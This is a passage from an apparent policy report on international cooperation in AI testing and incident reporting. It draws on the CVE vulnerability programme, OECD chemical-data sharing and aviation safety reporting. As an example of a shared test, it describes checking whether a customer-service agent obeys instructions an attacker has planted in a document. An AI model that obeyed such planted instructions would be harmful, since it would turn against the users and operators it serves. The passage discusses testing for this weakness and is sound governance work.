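An EU directive of 2022 had already called for a European database, so it was not simply a reaction to the scare. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) says ENISA has developed its own identification framework. But Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho, who is responsible for these services at ENISA, said in August 2026 that the database relies on CVE numbers and doesn't compete with them. If CVE stopped, Europe would still have a working database, but it would need another source of common numbers.

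ENISA has also gained influence inside CVE. It began assigning CVE numbers in 2024, and in November 2025 it became a "Root", which recruits and supervises other organisations that assign them. Carvalho said ENISA wanted to become a top-level Root, like CISA and MITRE, in the coming months. He described a system in which Europe, Japan and perhaps other regions each look after the organisations near them.

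This arrangement could protect the list against the loss of one contract without splitting it. If the list split completely, and Europe and the United States each gave the same flaw a different number, somebody would have to match tens of thousands of entries a year, and a hospital could miss a warning because its software recognised only one of the two numbers. Even so, CSO Online reports discussions about amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to refer to an ENISA identifier instead of CVE. An anonymous person close to CVE told the site that some Europeans don't want to depend on a US-funded system for their technical data.

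Other countries have the same worry but fewer alternatives. *The CVE Funding Crisis* (2025), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, concludes that the episode exposed the danger of relying on one registry worldwide. Singapore could build its own list, but few foreign companies would have a reason to use its numbers. A bloc with many software companies and a large market has a much better alternative.

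### Who pays and who decides in late 2026

CVE's funding looks safer than it did in 2025. CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract, and in January 2026 the CVE board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March". Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, understood that the programme no longer had to compete for leftover money and now had a protected place in CISA's budget. He no longer saw an urgent need for the foundation to take over. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said the programme was "fully funded".

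These assurances are difficult to check because the contract is secret. MITRE has refused to show it even to the board. CSO Online's anonymous source called it "a mystery contract with a mystery number". CISA was still the only federal sponsor in August 2026, so one agency could withdraw the money, and foreign governments would have no formal way to stop it.

Governance has changed less than funding. In September 2025 CISA published two documents that appeared to assert its control of the CVE Program, according to The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo*. Nick Andersen, then in charge of cybersecurity at CISA, argued in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program* that the leadership belonged to CISA. The program's board mainly gives advice, while MITRE has the final say on operations. Tod Beardsley, a board member who used to lead a CISA section on software flaws, wrote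 for the security company runZero (2026) that CISA holds three of the board's 24 seats but has outsized influence because it pays for everything.

In 2026 two Democratic members of Congress, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have written CVE into federal law. It would have created a 15-member board with authority over policy. CISA's director would have appointed the rotating members, including foreign officials, but could have removed them only for specific causes such as neglect of duty. The amendment would also have let CVE funds carry over from year to year and allowed voluntary contributions from abroad. The House Rules Committee did not select it for a vote, and the Senate's version of the bill did not mention CVE.

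Beardsley liked the idea of a board that could give MITRE instructions. But he feared that putting CVE openly under the US government would encourage other countries to create their own numbering systems, though he pointed out that foreigners readily cooperate with NASA and the US weather and ocean agency. Lindsey Cerkovnik, whose CISA office helped oversee CVE, welcomed legal recognition but warned Congress against rules so detailed that the programme could not adapt.

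The CVE programme needs to adapt because AI is finding software flaws much faster than people did. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) reports more than 67,000 new entries by 18 September 2026 and a forecast of about 96,000 for the year. CISA's new framework aims for better records, clearer governance and wider participation, but IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) notes that it has no deadlines. It still takes weeks or months for some flaws to get a CVE number. DiMolfetta's *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (2026) reports that Cerkovnik, the chief in question, was due to start another job in November.

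### Why everyone uses the same list

Users of CVE have to agree on very little. A CVE number identifies a flaw but doesn't specify how dangerous it is, who is to blame or how quickly anyone must repair it. Governments with different laws can use the same number without signing anything or paying. The United States probably funds the list because its own agencies and companies would need it even if nobody else used it.

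AI incident databases could work with similarly limited agreement, since two governments don't need the same legal definition of harm to give an event the same identification number. But an AI incident is harder to define than a software flaw. A flaw is in a particular program, and other researchers can often examine a copy, while an AI incident often has no clear boundaries. The CVE catalog of software flaws has rules for deciding when two problems count as one and which problems to exclude, and an AI incident database would need such rules even more.

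AI companies also have less reason to take part than software companies do. A software company that publishes a flaw can usually offer a repair at the same time, and its customers' security tools look for the CVE number. An AI developer may have no complete repair for a way around its safeguards. It can also change a model on its own servers without telling anyone, and outsiders can then no longer confirm the original problem. CVE has begun a pilot that lets selected AI companies assign numbers, but only to software flaws they find using their models, not to dangerous behaviour by the models themselves.

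No government has yet taken on the American role for AI incidents. The United States could afford to do so, but after April 2025 other governments would have good reason to ask for a share of control before relying on the result.

### Stable methods and measurable harms

Tests of AI capabilities become easier as models improve, whereas a toxicity test on rats doesn't become easier as chemists get better at their work. UK AISI needed harder networks within months of a model completing its simulated network attack. EN 18286, the first European AI standard to gain legal effect, took more than three years from request to citation. If governments took that long to agree on a hacking test, the best models would probably pass it before the first shared result appeared.

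Chemical test methods change too. The OECD mentions around 45 new test guidelines in explaining why testing pesticides has become more expensive since its 2010 report. But an old study usually keeps much of its value because a pesticide's active ingredient has the same structure in every country and will still have it in twenty years. By contrast, a developer may replace an AI model within months, and the behaviour of any one version can depend on its tools and settings.

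The OECD can also publish its chemical testing methods in full, because knowing the test doesn't change how a chemical behaves. AI institutes have to keep some tests secret from developers, who could train their models on them, but they also have to explain those tests well enough for other governments to trust the results.

Harm from chemicals is also easier to measure than harm from AI. A laboratory gives groups of animals different doses and counts the tumours or deaths in each group. Regulators often set the limit for people by dividing the highest dose with no harmful effect by 100, to allow for differences between animals and humans and among humans. There is no accepted way to convert an AI model's score on a hacking test into the number of extra attacks its release would cause. That number also depends on who uses the model and how well the victims protect themselves.

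Shared testing has not ended disagreement over chemical safety. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans, while the EU's food safety authority found it unlikely to cause cancer. Mutual acceptance of data survives such disputes because it does not require regulators to settle them. Governments could likewise share AI test results without first agreeing on how much risk is acceptable, provided they trusted the results.

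Chemical testing methods became stable partly because of the 1981 agreement. Countries had previously tested the same substances in different ways, and laboratories had more reason to settle on one method once they knew that every member would accept their results. A similar agreement could lead AI institutes to use the same forms, logs and scoring rules, most of which remain usable as models improve. It would help less with the tasks in a capability test, because the institutes would still have to replace them whenever models learned to solve them all.

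## Institutional designs that could reduce these failures

Members of the chemicals agreement must accept one another's data, Common Criteria members limit their recognition of one another's certificates where trust is lower, and users of the CVE list have almost no obligations. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) argued that governments deliberately design institutions differently to suit the problems they face. They compared institutions by who may join, which issues they cover, how much a central body does, who controls decisions and how easily the rules can change. Their sixteen conjectures link these features to four obstacles: disagreement over which deal to choose, temptation to cheat, a large or unequal set of parties, and uncertainty.

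Some of Koremenos and colleagues' conjectures conflict. If members have reason to cheat, a small group works better because it can shut out anyone who doesn't contribute. But if they disagree over whose version to adopt, a larger group helps because a government that loses to one partner may gain from another. A shared store of confidential incident reports has both problems. For such cases, they suggest strict entry rules to deal with cheating and a wider range of issues so that every member gets something it wants.

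The conjectures predict which designs governments will choose, but a popular design may still work badly. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently worked. Of the features negotiators can change, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make other treaties more effective. The review covers only treaties, so it can't show how well an informal network of AI institutes will work. But it gives some reason to prefer arrangements that save exporters money, as the chemicals system does, or that penalize violations.

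### Accepting results and keeping decisions

Governments disagree about how much AI risk to accept, and merging their rules would force them to settle that disagreement. They can avoid having to settle it by accepting one another's test results while making their own decisions, as chemical regulators do.

Suppose Britain and Canada start with one narrow test that checks whether a customer-service agent obeys instructions an attacker has planted in a document. They agree on the details, and their institutes run the test independently on the same model. If the results match, each country's inspectors check how the other's laboratory works, and both governments promise to accept each other's results without demanding a repeat. Canada could still require an agent to resist 99% of the planted instructions while Britain requires only 95%.

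The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends a similar order, starting with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations and leaving mutual recognition for later. Researchers in Beijing and Cambridge led the work, so the idea isn't only Western, though the report doesn't represent any government's position.

There are currently few repeat tests to avoid. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 30 provisions that make a national authority responsible for evaluation. Another 23 create institutes, toolkits or test programmes without requiring anyone to use a particular mechanism. The jurisdictions increasingly name the same kinds of check but rarely say what result is good enough. The lack of thresholds is less of an obstacle to sharing results than to merging rules, but a government that hasn't decided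 which scores would worry it will make little use of another country's results. Demand may grow, since Singapore has proposed a baseline set of required tests and, eventually, a way to accredit testers.

Recognizing each other's test results could also expose every member to the same test's blind spots and lead developers to choose the most lenient laboratory. Members can limit both risks by suspending laboratories that fail inspection, sharing test logs on request and remaining free to run different tests of their own. They would then give up only repeats of identical tests, which add little safety.

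### A small common record

Jurisdictions with different legal definitions of an incident can still share a common record if it contains only the facts everyone needs to identify an event: a reference number, the date, the country, the developer, the model, a short description and the kind of harm. Each jurisdiction would add its own questions and decide which events companies must report. A developer would fill in the common part once and send it to every authority concerned.

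Reporting systems could give each AI incident a shared number, as the CVE system does for software flaws. The World Internet Conference suggests common fields for the description of an incident, the systems involved, and the type and severity of harm, drawing on the OECD's form. Current forms serve different purposes. *FLARE-AI* (2026) audited several, including the OECD's framework, the AI Incident Database, and pages where OpenAI and Anthropic receive reports of security flaws through outside companies. One event could easily enter a developer's records as a software flaw and a public database as an incident. A shared number would let a reader connect the two entries without deciding which label is right.

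Developers could apply the same idea to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes templates with parts that a developer switches on for each jurisdiction. According to the paper, this is difficult because countries want different kinds of evidence and legal requirements are hard to turn into claims an auditor can check. Dates and model names cause far less trouble, so it makes sense to begin with them.

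A short incident record may leave out what other governments most need to know. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on incident reports for AI agents, recommends avoiding narrative text to protect privacy, and using categories broad enough that each contains enough reports. An engineer in Ottawa who reads only "unauthorised access, government website" won't learn how to protect her own site. The same paper suggests varying the detail with the purpose, so a public report would contain less than one investigators need to reproduce a failure. The common record could therefore be public and brief, with a reference number that authorised readers can use to find the full account.

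### A secretariat with several funders

Shared infrastructure needs someone to issue identification numbers, organise laboratory inspections and keep the contact list up to date. The AI institutes' Network leaves such work to whichever member coordinates it, and the CVE list of software vulnerabilities depends on one American agency's budget. A permanent secretariat with several funders would protect this work from a change of government in any one country.

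Suppose the secretariat costs €6 million a year, somewhat more than the one for chemicals, and no government may pay more than a quarter of that. If the largest funder left, the others would still cover at least 75% of the budget, and a reserve equal to one year's costs would fill the gap for four years, long enough to find a replacement. The staff would maintain records and methods but would not test unreleased models, so they would hold few secrets worth stealing.

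A central office also saves effort as membership grows. If ten institutes each deal directly with all the others, they have 45 relationships to maintain, but a secretariat reduces that to ten. Koremenos and colleagues expect governments to centralise more when there are many of them and when they can't easily see what the others are doing. The International Coffee Organization, for example, collected reports from importing countries on what exporters had shipped.

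Funders will want control in return, and Koremenos and colleagues predict that those who contribute most will get most of it. This could damage the secretariat's work. Lall (2017), in *Beyond institutional design*, used the first quantitative data set on the performance of international organisations and argued that the main obstacle is governments that use the organisation for narrow national ends, rather than disobedient staff. Organisations with more freedom to set their own policy performed better. Lall (2023), in *A Theory of Institutional Performance*, argues that institutional design can't reliably create or maintain this freedom, so limiting each funder's share may not secure it.

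His argument is a serious warning for a body that would judge which models are safe. It matters less for one that assigns numbers and schedules inspections, because members would quickly notice if it favoured someone. The limit on contributions is meant only to keep one government from closing the office by leaving, and it can't stop a powerful member from influencing what the office does.

### A default for failed talks, and payment for the side that gives way

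Governments have less reason to compromise if nothing happens when talks fail. To change this, they could agree in advance on a default that takes effect if they miss a deadline. For example, if they haven't written a common incident report form within 18 months, they would all use the OECD's, with the date, country and model name made compulsory.

Suppose governments A and B have rival testing standards. Agreeing on A's standard is worth 4 to A and 2 to B, while keeping separate standards is worth 3 to each, so B won't accept A's standard. If, after a deadline, neither government could use results obtained only under its national standard, separate standards would be worth only 1 to each, and B would do better by accepting A's.

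| Situation | Staying apart (A, B) | Agreeing on A's standard (A, B) | Does B gain by agreeing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No default | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | No |
| Default against separate standards | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | Yes |
| Staying apart worth 2.5, no payment | 2.5, 2.5 | 4, 2 | No |
| Staying apart worth 2.5, A pays B 1 | 2.5, 2.5 | 3, 3 | Yes |

With the default, both governments do better by agreeing than by keeping separate standards. But the default creates no new value, because their combined total is 6 both before it is imposed and after they agree, and B ends up worse off than when it started. The default is worth imposing only if separate standards cause harm that neither government counts, such as duplicate work for companies or warnings that never reach another country. B also won't accept such a default voluntarily if it expects to be the one that concedes. The European Union can impose a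 default on its members and Congress can impose one on the states, but nobody can impose one on the American and Chinese governments.

The default must also say whose text applies. Otherwise A and B are back in the opening game, with neither sure which side will give way. The default should also take effect automatically. The European Commission could have replaced the late AI standards with common specifications, but it said it wasn't planning to, so the committee had little reason to hurry. California's offer to accept an equivalent federal rule has a better fallback, because the state's own rule stays in force in the meantime, though this puts little pressure on the federal government.

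The most ambitious AI proposal of this kind would restrict access to computer chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Only countries with a certified system for regulating frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. This would give countries that import chips a strong reason to join, and the threat is plausible because one to three companies control many steps of the chip supply chain. It would put little pressure on the United States, which would help decide who gets the chips.

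Mengesha proposes a milder default for emergencies, in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments would file plans in a registry saying what they will do if a given event occurs. A public authority would check these plans for gaps and conflicts, so that nobody has to negotiate from scratch during a crisis. He recognises that companies prefer to stay vague, because publishing which events would make them act limits their freedom and weakens their position in negotiations. To counter this, he would offer companies with better plans lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and make companies forfeit a bond if they don't act as promised.

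With any default, a party that likes it may stall until it takes effect. Negotiators can reduce this risk by choosing a default that everyone can accept but nobody prefers, and by having it expire after a year or two.

Payment has the advantage that both sides gain by accepting it. When staying apart is worth 2.5 to each side, a transfer of 1 from A to B leaves each with 3, as the table shows. A could pay by training B's staff, giving B computing time or hosting fewer of the shared offices. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty included a similar bargain, offering peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Koremenos and colleagues point out that every issue added to a deal also gives someone another chance to hold it up, and that failure to agree on one issue can prevent agreement on the rest.

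Shorter agreements also help, because a government has less to gain by holding out for better terms if they will last only two years. They would suit AI tests, which soon become outdated as models improve. But members have to bargain again at each renewal, which is harder in a large group. Commodity agreements with about forty members are renegotiated much less often than monetary agreements among the G7's seven large economies.

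### A small group with published entry conditions

Negotiations among dozens of countries are slow, and one careless member can expose the secrets a group shares. Three or four capable institutes could start alone and publish the conditions for others to join. A new member might have to pass an inspection, protect confidential files and contribute staff or tests. Before full membership, it could accept the group's results while it builds its own laboratory, as the chemicals system allows.

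Entry conditions also help show whether a government intends to take part. A government that makes substantial concessions to join probably does, whereas a signature that requires no concessions is weak evidence of what the signatory will do. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of the World Trade Organization, which requires candidates to change important domestic economic rules before they join. The laboratory experiments with students also support starting small.

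Belfield imagines his agency growing out of the AI institutes' Network. The institutes would first test frontier models, then strengthen the Network, agree on safeguards at AI summits, monitor whether countries follow them, and finally trial data centre inspections. He thinks this could take years or decades. So far the Network has completed little more than the start of this plan, and its members haven't agreed on safeguards that anyone could monitor.

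*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, collects objections to an "IAEA for AI", including that AI develops faster than institutions can respond. It also describes proposals for hybrids that borrow functions from several bodies, such as the UN's climate science panel and its civil aviation agency. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that industry might capture an IAEA-style agency. The nuclear precedent was also slow, as the treaty that strengthened the IAEA's role came eleven years after governments founded the agency in 1957. Belfield responds that frontier training needs huge, visible data centres and scarce chips, so inspectors would have only five to ten large companies to watch. He says his case would be much weaker if developers learned to train comparable models with less computing power or across many sites.

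Countries that join late must accept rules they didn't write, so the group can look like a club of rich countries giving orders. The founders can partly address this by giving newcomers a full vote and reopening the rules every few years. A group that exchanges secret test results should stay small, but it can still open its public record and testing software to everyone from the first day.

### A neutral recipient for confidential reports

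Companies hesitate to report their own failures to an authority that can fine them. American aviation handles this by having one agency collect reports and another impose penalties. As *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes, NASA runs the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System on behalf of the aviation regulator. A pilot can describe a mistake to NASA, which has no power to take away a licence.

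An AI incident-reporting body could receive a developer's report, warn any government whose systems are at risk, and later publish the lessons without names. The body would need a deadline for its own warnings, perhaps 24 hours, and a named contact in each country. Many countries aren't ready for this. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that only about a quarter had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

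European aviation law allows reporting to be both mandatory and confidential. It requires some reports, accepts others voluntarily, removes names, and promotes a "just culture", under which staff aren't punished for honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests a similar approach for the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. *Beyond Training* (2026) goes further and recommends keeping operators, regulators and accident investigators separate, arguing that otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

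Industry could also run the body that receives reports. Banking, electricity and other industries have information-sharing and analysis centres, where members warn one another about attacks. For AI, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends dedicated systems through which developers, other companies and governments would share incident reports, threat intelligence and security lessons. The paper draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked information sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among priorities for AI security. Some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, but the examples they disclose concern services such as security testing and auditing, not information sharing.

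The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, already has an information-sharing agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found few public details of how it works. He also explains that fear of American competition law, even when exaggerated, may discourage developers from cooperating, because rivals who exchange sensitive information or agree to delay a product can look like a cartel. He recommends legal safe harbours and clearer official guidance. An industry centre would still leave out governments and victims unless its rules required members to warn them.

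Removing names from reports protects an AI developer less than it protects a pilot. There are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a distinctive failure may identify the company. The body could publish reports in batches after a delay, but companies would still need legal limits on how authorities may use what they submit.

The most difficult objection to those limits is that a company could confess in confidence to escape the consequences. Lawmakers can protect the report but not the conduct it describes, so a regulator could still investigate using evidence from victims or its own inspectors. A company would lose the protection if it reported late or hid important facts, and victims would have to be told what had happened to them. These conditions make companies less willing to use the channel, so reporting probably has to be compulsory for serious events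 and voluntary only for near misses.

### When exclusive control is worth more

None of these designs helps if a government gains more from exclusive control than it could get from any agreement. Suppose government A alone has a new model, and exclusive control of it is worth 7 to A. Agreement is worth only 6 to A and B combined, so A would lose by agreeing even if B handed over its entire share. A default could change A's decision only by making exclusive control less valuable, and B cannot do that.

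Agreement is sometimes possible even when the price of access is high. If exclusive control were worth 5 to A and left B with 0.5, B could pay A anything from 1 to 1.5 for access and neither would lose. But A has good reason to claim that control is worth 7 instead of 5. Britain's experience in September 2026 may have been an example, since the Americans first asked developers to hold models back and then let the British tests continue.

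The United States probably places a very high value on seeing some dangerous AI capabilities first. Its officials may learn of weaknesses in foreign networks before anyone else, or want time to repair their own. Voting rules in a joint agency won't compensate them for losing that advantage. Koremenos and colleagues argue that governments abandon institutions that don't benefit them over the long run, so a better constitution would not keep an unwilling member in the agency.

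When one government holds out, the others can still build what doesn't need its consent, including a common incident record, laboratory inspections and tests of models with published weights. They can also give the holdout more reason to agree by developing expertise it lacks, as UK AISI has done with cyber tests. If a rival developer catches up, exclusive control loses its value, and a group that has kept its membership open and its methods working could then admit the holdout within months.
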